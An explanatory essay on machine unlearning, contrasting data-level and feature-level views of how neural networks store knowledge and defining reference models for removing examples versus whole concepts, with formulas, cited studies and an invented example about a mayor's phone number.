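# How neural networks store knowledge, as training records or as shared features, and what can be removed from them

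## What a trained network contains and two ways to describe it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them little by little as it works through examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of these numbers, and most of their examples come from the web. Some of that text is private, some is under copyright, and some could help someone do harm. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of such material from a trained network without the expense of training a new one.

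Privacy was the original motive for removing knowledge from trained models. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) trace it to Mario Costeja González, who in 2014 successfully sued Google Spain over search results that showed outdated information about his past financial difficulties. The case helped establish a "right to be forgotten" in European law. A language model cannot meet such a demand by dropping a link, as a search engine can. Copyright holders have a related complaint about models that reproduce protected text, and researchers have tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. In safety work, the request usually comes from developers and researchers who want a model that cannot help anyone build a biological or chemical weapon. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point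 out that a privacy request concerns particular examples, whereas a request to remove dangerous knowledge covers all knowledge of that kind, including what the model learned from texts nobody listed.

### Weights, activations and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, a small calculation loosely modelled on a nerve cell. It multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer of neurons by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

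A network computes its activations anew for each input, using weights that stay the same. Removing knowledge permanently requires changing the weights, but much of the evidence about what knowledge a network contains comes from its activations, and it is not always easy to tell from them how to change the weights.

Training a language model works by prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the token that really came next had a low probability, the loss (a measure of error) is high. Gradient descent then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

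$$w_{s+1} = w_s - \epsilon \nabla_w L(w_s)$$

Here $w_s$ stands for the weights after step $s$ and $L$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla_w L$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and the learning rate $\epsilon$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the text is a forum post with a phone number in it, the step makes those digits slightly more probable after the words before them by slightly changing many weights. The next step, on a recipe or a court report, changes many of the same weights again. The procedure keeps no record of which example caused which part of the change.

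So a trained network has no table of entries to look up. Aslam and colleagues write that, unlike a database, a network does not keep information in "discrete, easily localizable units". They add that networks do not literally store data, though they may encode information from it; "store" is shorthand. As a result, deleting a record from a company's database does not remove its influence on any model already trained on it, as Makovska (2026) notes in *Memory Undone*.

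A network also could not keep a full copy of its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a model with 8 billion weights (about 32 gigabytes on disk) trained on 15 trillion tokens (about 7 terabytes). To measure how much a network can hold, they trained small language models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can do better than chance only by storing the strings themselves. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. If that rate carries over to 8 billion weights (their own models had at most 1.5 billion), the total is about 29 billion bits, or one five-hundredth of a bit per training token, which is too little to store most of the text word for word. But a ten-digit phone number takes only about 33 bits, so the network could in principle hold several hundred million of them, not counting the bits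 needed to link each one to a name.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has trained a language model on a large collection of web pages. One forum post in the collection contains the phone number of Ada Lindqvist, the fictional mayor of a town, and forty news pages mention that she is mayor. Thousands of pages, from textbooks to gardening advice, contain information about biology, which has nothing to do with her.

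The forum post is a record, a particular item of training data. Ada's position as mayor is a repeated fact, and biology is a concept, a subject that many training examples express. Ada wants her number removed, and after she leaves office she may also want the model to stop calling her mayor. The developer's safety staff want to remove much of the biology because they are worried about pathogens. All of these requests concern the same set of weights.

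### The data-level view

One way to describe the model's knowledge is by the training examples that caused it. On this data-level view, removal means undoing the effect of certain examples. The obvious standard of success is the reference model, which is the model that training without those examples would have produced.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gives the view its strongest form. He proves that, as the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the output $y$ of a network for a new input $x$ approaches

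$$y = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b$$

The sum runs over the training examples $x_i$. $K(x, x_i)$ measures how similarly the network's outputs for $x$ and $x_i$ respond to changes in the weights, added up over the course of training. $a_i$ reflects how sensitive the loss on example $i$ was to the network's output, and $b$ is the output of the untrained network. Every answer is then a weighted sum of contributions from training examples, and the network's weights amount to a sum of those examples, each stored as its gradient.

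Removing the term for Ada's forum post from the sum would not necessarily delete the post's influence. The similarity $K$ depends on the path the weights took during training, and that path would have been different without the post, so every other term would change too, if only slightly. The proof also assumes vanishingly small steps, and Domingos leaves open how well the result holds for larger ones.

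Even so, the view leads to definite predictions about removal, which depend on two quantities. Memorisation is the part of a model's success on an example that depends on that example having been in the training data. Cross-influence is the effect that training on one example has on the predictions for another. When both are low, as Triantafillou and colleagues explain, removing an example changes nothing. When memorisation is high and cross-influence is low, the model does worse on that example and little else changes. When both are high, other predictions get worse as well.

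Ada's phone number should be easy to remove, because no other page would let a model guess it and few other predictions depend on it. The fact that she is mayor is harder to remove because it appears on forty news pages. Even if the developer perfectly removed one page's influence, the fact would remain because of the other thirty-nine, so the developer would have to find all forty. For biology, the developer would have to find thousands of pages, and some, such as the gardening advice, have no label that would bring them up in a search. On the data-level view, then, a large part of the difficulty is finding all the relevant pages.

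### The feature-level view

The other description covers what happens inside the network when it answers. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in French or a place being in Texas, that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations. On the feature-level view, knowledge consists of features and the connections between them. Many examples share each feature, and removing knowledge means changing the features.

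Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) show this for one fact in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To follow the computation, they built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million features. In this approximation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. In the real model, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

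At least part of this answer comes from features the model also uses for other questions. A developer who tried to make the model forget that Austin is the capital of Texas by targeting the Texas features would also affect everything else it knows about Texas. But the same experiment found a "shortcut" route to the answer alongside the two-step one. The method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so the clear cases are a selected sample.

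They did not work with single neurons because a neuron often takes part in several seemingly unrelated functions. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Neurons can still be a useful unit of description. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's computation as features extracted with sparse autoencoders, a standard tool. The feature-level view does not depend on which unit turns out to be better.

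This view leads to nearly the opposite predictions from the data-level view in the invented case. Biology looks feasible to remove, because features that respond to cells or enzymes do so in any text, listed or not, which lets the developer target the whole subject. But removing it could also damage knowledge of medicine and chemistry, which probably use some of the same features. Ada's office presumably depends on a link between a representation of her and a general one for mayors, so the developer has to remove the link and keep the general representation. The developer may have nothing to target for her phone number, because the features for digits are used for every number in the training data, and a string that occurred once need not have a feature of its own.

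### One set of weights, two descriptions

Both descriptions are of the same numbers, but researchers mostly use them to answer different questions. A researcher can leave out a training example and retrain the network, or switch off a component, and see what changes. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two kinds of study share their main techniques and give complementary information about the same model.

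Domingos does see a conflict, and takes his result to cast doubt on the common belief that deep networks discover new representations of their data. His conclusion seems stronger than the theorem supports. The equation relates inputs and training examples to outputs, and it holds whatever structure lies in between. If the network has formed a representation of Texas, the effect of that representation will appear inside the similarity measure $K$. The experiment with California and Sacramento is direct evidence that such structure exists and that the model uses it.

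Measurements suggest that networks store a mixture of training records and shared features. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual samples until their capacity was full, and then memorisation fell as they began to learn reusable patterns. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) found that memorised and ordinary text draw on partly different components of the weights. At one layer of a model with 7 billion weights, the half of the components that on average matter least to the loss responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text. The paper places facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" between training records and shared features, since a fact is specific but not tied to any one wording. Ada's office is a fact of that kind. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), by contrast, memorisation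 was built on top of general machinery, and the parts of a model that handled new cases correctly appeared to be a subset of the parts it used for memorised noise.

### The argument that targeted removal is infeasible

This mixing is the usual explanation for why removal is hard. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) blames standard training for fusing the details of single examples with general features in one set of weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, makes a similar point about facts: they share representations with other knowledge, so changing one can affect unrelated ones. Pressed to its conclusion, the reasoning goes like this:

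1. A network holds any piece of knowledge across many weights.
2. Those weights also serve other knowledge.
3. Changing them therefore damages the other knowledge.
4. Targeted removal therefore fails.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) presents a related theorem for diffusion models, a common type of image generator. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far a method falls short of perfect erasure, $\gamma$ the damage to neighbouring concepts, and $\kappa$ the entanglement, or how much the unwanted concept shares with its neighbours. Under the theorem's conditions, $\gamma \geq \kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$, where $L$ is a positive constant. If $\kappa$ is above zero, no method can both erase the concept perfectly and preserve its neighbours perfectly. This conclusion is weaker than step 4 because the unavoidable damage may be small when $\kappa$ is small, and the inequality alone does not give the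 size of $\kappa$ for a phone number or for biology.

Each step of the argument can be tested. Step 1 has some support, since *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that ordinary training can scatter memorised text arbitrarily through a model. But knowledge can be scattered without being shared; for example, a phone number could be spread across a million weights in a combination that nothing else uses. Step 2 therefore needs separate evidence, which researchers can get by measuring how much two bodies of knowledge overlap inside the model.

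Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested step 3 in a controlled experiment, reported in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia text, varied how strongly the training separated biology from everything else, and applied the same three removal methods to each model. For an equal amount of forgetting, the best-separated models lost about four times less of the other knowledge under two of the methods, and 1.3 times less under the third, where the difference was within the noise. Entanglement therefore seems to cause damage, as step 3 requires. It also comes in degrees, and a developer can reduce it during training.

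Step 4 depends on what counts as failure. A model never trained on biology would also be worse at medicine, so correctly removing biology would cause some loss in related subjects. If removing one phone number caused the same loss, all of it would be damage.

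## Deciding whether to remove examples, a fact or a concept

Whether a loss counts as damage depends on the goal of the removal request. The goal may be a model like one trained without the listed pages, or like one trained without any page on the subject. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for both goals, and so have sometimes judged methods built for one by the standard of the other. They call the first goal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the second. Plainer names are example removal and concept removal.

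The distinction between removing examples and removing a concept is based on an older one, between training and learning. Training lowers the error on a finite set of examples, while learning lowers the expected error on the whole population they were sampled from, including texts the model has never seen. Removing examples reverses the training on those examples, and removing a concept reverses the learning.

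### Two reference models

Let $D$ be the training data, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $\mathcal{A}(D)$ the model it produces. $S$ is the forget set, and $D \setminus S$ is the training data with $S$ taken out. The reference model for example removal is

$$\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$$

For concept removal, let $S^{\text{full}}$ be all the examples in $D$ that express the concept. The forget set $S$ may be only a sample of them. The reference model is

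$$\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a data set of shapes, from which a developer removes two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three shapes still recognises the two circles, because many other circles remain, but fails on the star, because few other stars are left. After concept removal, the model would fail on every circle and star.

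If the forget set already contains every example of the concept, the two reference models are the same. This is true for Ada's phone number, which occurs in a single post, but it is true for her office only if the developer has found all forty news pages.

To avoid the expense of retraining, a removal algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ starts from the trained model and tries to reach the same result. "The same" needs some care, because training is partly random: two runs on the same data, with different starting weights or a different order of examples, give slightly different models. The usual definition, which goes back to Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2021), compares probabilities. For every $D$, $S$ and $R$, it requires

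$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D)$ is the model the algorithm returns when it receives the trained model, the forget set and the training data. $R$ is any set of possible weight settings, such as all those that make the model complete Ada's number. $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small additional difference between them. If both are zero, the algorithm produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining does.

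With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.1. If one in a thousand retrained models would complete the number, at most about 1.1 in a thousand treated models may do so. The first inequality rules out removing too much. If 99% of models retrained without one news page would still call Ada the mayor, at least about 90% of treated models must too, so an algorithm that made the model deny that she is mayor would fail.

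For concept removal, Triantafillou and colleagues replace $S$ with $S^{\text{full}}$ in the reference model, while the algorithm still receives only $S$. They call this a sketch of a definition and leave open how to measure closeness.

### Measuring what the model owes to one example

How far a reference model lies from the original depends on how much the model owes to the examples in question. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation score of an example as

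$$\text{mem}(\mathcal{A}, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ is its answer in the training data, and $f$ is a model from a random training run. The first term is the chance that a model gives that answer after training on everything, and the second is the chance after training on everything except this example. Feldman counts an example as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" would score high, since no model would give that answer without training on it.

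Cross-influence uses the same subtraction, but looks at the answer to a different example $j$:

$$\text{xinf}(\mathcal{A}, D, i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) treats memorisation as the influence of a training example on itself, which is why it is also called self-influence.

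In the invented case, $x_i$ is the text before the phone number and $y_i$ is the digits. Suppose the model predicts the digits with probability 0.90 if the forum post was in training and 0.001 if it was not. The memorisation score is 0.90 − 0.001 = 0.899. For Ada's office, suppose the probability is 0.95 with all forty news pages and 0.94 with one left out, so that page's score is 0.01. The model predicts the office with a slightly higher probability than the number, but the office has a much lower score because the score measures only how much the prediction depends on one example. The page's cross-influence on the other thirty-nine is also about 0.01 if they all state the fact in much the same way.

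The same subtraction works for a whole set of examples. If leaving out all forty pages lowered the probability to 0.03, the score of the set would be 0.92, whereas the forty single scores add up to only 0.40. Each page is almost redundant while the others are there, so a developer who scores pages one by one will underestimate their combined effect on the model.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They trained 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion weights, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand of the records were unique, and the rest formed a hundred groups of five near-duplicates, which differed by a single token. Self-influence, measured as a change in loss, averaged 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with near-duplicates. But when prompted with the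 questions, the models gave answers about five times closer to the original text for the records with near-duplicates. A low self-influence score for one copy is therefore not evidence that the text is safe from extraction.

Exact scores are impractical to compute for large models. Feldman and Zhang calculate that scoring 50,000 examples exactly would require millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand models on random subsets and compared the models trained on a given example with those trained without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, did the same for text, with 400 small models per data set, each trained on a random quarter of the documents. Training on subsets changes the scores for repeated facts. A random quarter would contain only about ten of Ada's forty pages, so each page would matter more than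 it does in the full training data.

### What perfect example removal changes

The scores fit the three outcomes that Triantafillou and colleagues predict for a correct example removal. One news page scores about 0.01 for its influence both on itself and on other text, so removing it should leave the model unchanged. The forum post scores 0.899 on itself and has little influence on anything else, so the model should lose only the number. Both scores could be high if, for example, a single page described a rare orchid that several travel pages mention in passing. Removing that page should make the model worse at the travel pages as well.

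Feldman and Zhang found many cases of this last kind in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For 1,298 of its 50,000 test images, correct recognition depended substantially on exactly one memorised training image. When they removed all the training images with a memorisation score of at least 0.3, about a third of the collection, accuracy on new images fell by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed the same number at random.

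The reference model also has such losses, like the loss in medicine when biology is removed, so they are not collateral damage. When cross-influence is high, a method that caused no harm would have left some of the example's influence in place.

At the other extreme, example removal can require no change to the model. It is meant to take away only what the model knows because of the forget set. If the model would have known it anyway, $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$ is practically the same as $\mathcal{A}(D)$ and the developer can leave the weights alone, as Zhao and colleagues had already observed in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024). Triantafillou and colleagues state the condition as every example in the forget set having a very low memorisation score. This seems too loose for large forget sets, because each of Ada's forty pages has a very low score, but removing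 all forty would still change the model a great deal.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model could complete word for word from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Some passages had near-duplicates in the data, others survived in shorter fragments, and some were predictable, such as counting sequences. When the filters also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. The first retraining fully met the standard for removing examples, but it would probably not have satisfied someone who wanted the model to stop producing the text.

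An unchanged model is therefore hard to interpret. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that most removal methods barely altered the internal structure of two models on TOFU, a benchmark built on facts about fictitious authors. This could mean that the methods correctly removed examples or that they failed to remove a concept, and only the model's behaviour can show which.

### The case of differential privacy

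Training methods that satisfy differential privacy keep every memorisation score low from the start. Differential privacy guarantees that no single record has much effect on the outcome of training. Developers usually achieve it by capping how far each example can move the weights at each step and adding random noise. Formally, the guarantee consists of the same two inequalities as above, with $\mathcal{A}(D)$ on one side and $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x\})$ on the other. A removal algorithm that returns the trained model unchanged, so that $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) = \mathcal{A}(D)$, therefore satisfies the definition of removal for a single record. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) restates a theorem by Sekhari and colleagues in which the removal procedure does this.

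How close this comes to having removed the record depends on $\varepsilon$. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, with differential privacy throughout. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), $\varepsilon$ is at most 2 and $\delta$ is about one in ten billion for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, if such a model would produce a phone number with probability 0.001 when trained without the post, training with the post could raise that probability to at most 0.0074, averaged over training runs. In the invented model, which has no such protection, the probability reached 0.90.

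The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. For $k$ records the bound becomes $k\varepsilon$, and VaultGemma's developers count repeated sequences as separate records. Two copies of the post would raise the limit for Ada's number to 0.055, and three would raise it to 0.40. With four copies the formula gives a value above 1, so it no longer limits the probability. These are worst cases and the real probabilities may be far lower, but the developers sampled some documents up to seven times. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) studies the general form of this limit, the "deletion capacity", which is the number of records a model can unlearn without losing accuracy, and determines it exactly for methods based on differential privacy.

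Differential privacy does little for concept removal. VaultGemma, a Google model trained with differential privacy, essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but it can generally supply one that appears in many (Sinha and McKenna, 2025). Removing biology from it would take as substantial a change as in any other model.

Ada's office lies somewhere in between, and forty pages may be too few for the model to learn it. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. Without privacy protection, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With $\varepsilon = 30$ it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below it learned none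 of them even at that rate. The data set was tiny, so the thresholds will not carry over to a large model. But VaultGemma also learned less, scoring 11% on a trivia test, against 40% for a comparable model without the protection.

### Concepts that nobody can list

Triantafillou and colleagues concede that a developer often cannot list all of $S^{\text{full}}$, as with the thousands of biology pages. Methods built to remove examples tend to fail badly when the list is incomplete. A partial forget set also leaves it unclear which concept to remove. Twenty pages about viruses could represent virology, biology or textbook prose, and each interpretation implies a different reference model. With large language models, researchers often cannot see the training data, and the texts they use as a forget set may never have been part of it.

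For some abilities, the reference model does not exist even in principle. An image model's ability to detect edges may come from almost any photograph, so there is no natural set of examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such general abilities from their definition. Biology is a less extreme case, but its boundary is also unclear, so somebody has to decide whether gardening advice belongs to $S^{\text{full}}$.

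One objection to new terms is that the field already has "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that both goals start from data, because in both cases the developer gives an algorithm a forget set. Depending on the examples, the same procedure may do nothing, remove one record or remove a whole concept, and it is unclear whether "data unlearning" names the procedure or the result. The reply is fair, but it supports precise definitions more than new words. The older terms would work equally well if everyone defined each one by its reference model.

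### Deletion or policy

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, also want to separate the two meanings of the term, but they make the opposite choice and reserve "machine unlearning" for what they call dataset-defined deletion, which is the same as untraining. A buyer or regulator who reads that a developer has "unlearned" something should therefore ask which reference model the developer meant.

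Most other requests are, in their view, policy-defined behaviour control, meaning that someone has to decide what the model should and should not do because the training data cannot determine it. If a model is to forget how to make bombs, someone must choose whether that covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of chemistry. Removing the fact that Paris is the capital of France likewise requires a decision about whether the model may still place the Eiffel Tower in the capital.

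The two papers disagree about dangerous knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues hold that removing it has a reference model, even if nobody can build that model, while Yoon and colleagues treat removal as a matter of policy. Much of the disagreement goes away once someone decides what counts as dangerous knowledge, because that decision determines which examples belong to $S^{\text{full}}$. It remains when the desired model does not correspond to any training run. For example, safety staff may want a model that is ignorant of pathogens but as good at medicine as before, which training without the biology pages would probably not produce. Yoon and colleagues hold that a method designed to preserve an ability that came from the forget set is not performing deletion, however useful it may be. Their description seems better for such a request, and the developer needs a written policy to test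 against.

Yoon and colleagues set a strict standard for deletion. Suppose a company trained its model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions generated by another company's model, and this made it better at mathematics in general. To meet the standard, the model must lose whatever part of that improvement it would lack if it had been trained without the solutions. Refusing the original questions would not be enough. Where retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues accept a substitute, such as the last version of the model saved before the data was added, provided that the developer states what the substitute stands for.

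Retraining a model without the listed examples does not always give the person making the request what they want. The model may still be able to reproduce the deleted text from copies elsewhere in the training data, or it may make up an answer where it used to give a correct one. Yoon and colleagues reply that deletion never guaranteed that a model would stay silent or answer accurately, and that anyone who wants either is asking for a policy. Ada presumably cares about her number rather than one forum post, so she should ask the developer to look for every copy of it.

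Perfect retraining can also harm the people whose records stay in the data. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the entire data set by requesting deletions, even though the same tasks are secure without deletions. They do not claim this for language models in general, but their result is a reason not to treat closeness to the retrained model as a complete privacy standard.

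A developer may instead want to correct a fact, which researchers call model editing. For example, when Ada leaves office, the developer may want the model to name her successor. It is natural to compare the edited model with one that had the correct information from the start.

| Request | Correct reference model |
|---|---|
| Remove one forum post with a phone number | $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$, where $S$ is the post |
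| Remove the phone number wherever it occurs | $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ is every copy |
| Withdraw one newspaper's page about the mayor | $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$, which will probably still know the fact |
| Remove the fact that Ada is mayor | $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, without any of the forty pages |
| Replace the fact with her successor's name | A model trained on corrected pages |
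| Delete texts used without permission | $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$, without any ability that came only from those texts |
| Remove biology | $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, which the developer can only approximate |
| Block help with pathogens but keep all of medicine | None; a written policy takes its place |
| Remove a general ability such as edge detection | None that follows naturally from the data |

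## How the same weights store examples and features

A reference model defines what a removal should achieve, but a developer who cannot afford to retrain must achieve it by changing weights that also store the rest of the model's knowledge. Whether this can work depends on how the network distributes its knowledge across its weights. Philosophers were debating this question decades before anyone wanted to remove personal information from a chatbot.

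### A network that judged sixteen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The network had sixteen input units, which received each proposition as a string of ones and zeros, four hidden neurons, and a single output, where a value near 1 meant "true" and a value near 0 meant "false". They then trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions and one more. Its weights differed from the first network's throughout. If networks stored each proposition in its own place, the second network should have looked like the first with something added. No part of either network encoded only one proposition, because every judgement depended on many weights, each of which affected many judgements.

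Ramsey, Stich and Garon were challenging the everyday notion of belief, which supposes that beliefs can act separately. People say, for example, that someone took an umbrella because of a belief about rain and not because of another belief that the same person holds. If human memory works like these networks, they argued, nothing in the head fits that description. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, replied with a counterexample, a network in which the same units and connections encode several pieces of information, but not all of that information is causally active at once.

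Someone who wants to remove a proposition needs to know something slightly different, namely whether any change to the weights would alter one judgement and leave the other fifteen alone. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the network's output for proposition $i$, so that a small change $\Delta w$ in the weights alters that output by about $g_i \cdot \Delta w$. To lower the first output by $c$ and keep the rest, the developer needs

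$$g_1 \cdot \Delta w = -c, \qquad g_i \cdot \Delta w = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 2, \ldots, 16$$

These are only 16 equations, and a network of this shape has 73 adjustable numbers: 68 connections and 5 biases (constants added to each neuron's total). The equations have a solution unless $g_1$ is an exact weighted sum of the other fifteen gradients. The smallest solution has length $c / \lVert g_1^{\perp} \rVert$, where $g_1^{\perp}$ is the part of $g_1$ at right angles to all the others. The more the first proposition shares with the others, the shorter that part is and the larger the change has to be. Large changes are risky because the approximation behind the equations holds only for small ones.

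So it may be possible to change a network's judgement of one proposition separately, even if no separate part of the network stores that proposition. But the equations keep only the fifteen listed judgements fixed, and the network's answer to any other proposition may change. For a language model, the vast majority of propositions would not be on any list.

### Five features in two dimensions

Arora and colleagues cite Smolensky (1986) for the view that the concepts a network uses need not line up with its individual neurons. Superposition is a specific account of how they could fail to. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to draw. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. The model squeezes it into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ hidden numbers and then tries to rebuild the original:

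$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

$W$ is a table of weights with one column per feature. The column $W_i$ is the direction in the hidden space that stands for feature $i$, and the model uses the same column to write the feature into $h$ and to read it out. $b$ is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance.

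Representing one more feature reduces the model's training loss, but overlap between the directions of two features increases it, because the presence of one then looks like a weak presence of the other. Elhage and colleagues call this overlap interference. Without the ReLU, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of another feature, so the model stores only the $m$ most important features, at right angles to each other. With the ReLU, and with features that are rarely active, the model stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, with two hidden dimensions and five equally important features, each active in 5% of inputs, the five directions form a regular pentagon.

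Suppose the features are pathogens, enzymes, recipes, tennis and mayors, in that order around the pentagon, and each direction has length 1. The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is cos 72° = 0.31 for neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 for the others. If an input is only about pathogens, $W^\top W x$ is 1 for pathogens, 0.31 for enzymes and mayors, and −0.81 for recipes and tennis. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which is correct for features absent from the input, but leaves false signals of 0.31 for enzymes and mayors.

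The trained models removed such signals with a negative bias, and made the directions a little longer to compensate. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, for instance, the output for pathogens is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and the output for enzymes is 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, so the model reconstructs a fully active feature perfectly as long as it is the only one. When two features are active at once, the reconstruction can be badly wrong. With directions of length 1 and no bias, an input about both pathogens and recipes gives 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for enzymes, which do not occur in the input. The arrangement is still useful because only about 2% of inputs contain more than one of the five features.

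### Removing one of the five

A developer who knows the direction for pathogens, $W_1$, can erase whatever lies along it from the hidden numbers:

$$h' = h - (W_1 \cdot h)\, W_1$$

The output for pathogens is then zero for every input. But removing one of the two dimensions leaves the other four features on a single line. Enzymes and mayors keep a length of 0.95, pointing opposite ways, while recipes and tennis keep a length of 0.59. The overlap between features is a bigger problem than the weaker signals. Recipes now point the same way as enzymes, so an input purely about recipes gives 0.35 for recipes and 0.56 for enzymes. The model therefore misclassifies every recipe as an enzyme and, by symmetry, all tennis as mayors.

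The developer could instead set the first column of $W$ to zero. Pathogens then contribute nothing to $h$, and the model reads nothing out for them. The overlaps among the other four features don't change, and those features improve slightly because pathogens no longer interfere with them. The first method also removes the pathogen feature completely, but it harms the other four.

The two methods differ in what the developer has to know. In the toy model the features are the inputs, so each column comes with a label. A language model receives tokens, and its earlier layers have to compute a feature such as "pathogens" from them. Researchers can estimate a feature's direction from activations, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Texas, which is enough for the first method. For the second, they would also have to find all the weights that write to the direction and read from it.

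One step of the infeasibility argument is that the weights behind one piece of knowledge also serve other knowledge. The five features share two dimensions, but the two weights in the pathogens column serve only pathogens, so overlap among activations is weak evidence that the weights overlap. In the network with sixteen propositions, though, the same weights did serve several propositions at once.

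How much a projection damages depends on the neighbourhood. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature, roughly its share of a dimension, as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and a corner of the pentagon scores 1/2.5 = 2/5. When the researchers put 400 features into models with 30 hidden dimensions, the models favoured pairs of features that pointed in exactly opposite directions, with a score of 1/2 each, over a wide range of sparsity. Projecting out one member of such a pair would erase the other as well, and leave features at right angles to the pair untouched. The researchers warn that it is very unclear which of these findings carry over to real networks, and they suspect that the neat geometry belongs partly to the toy.

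### When a model stores examples instead

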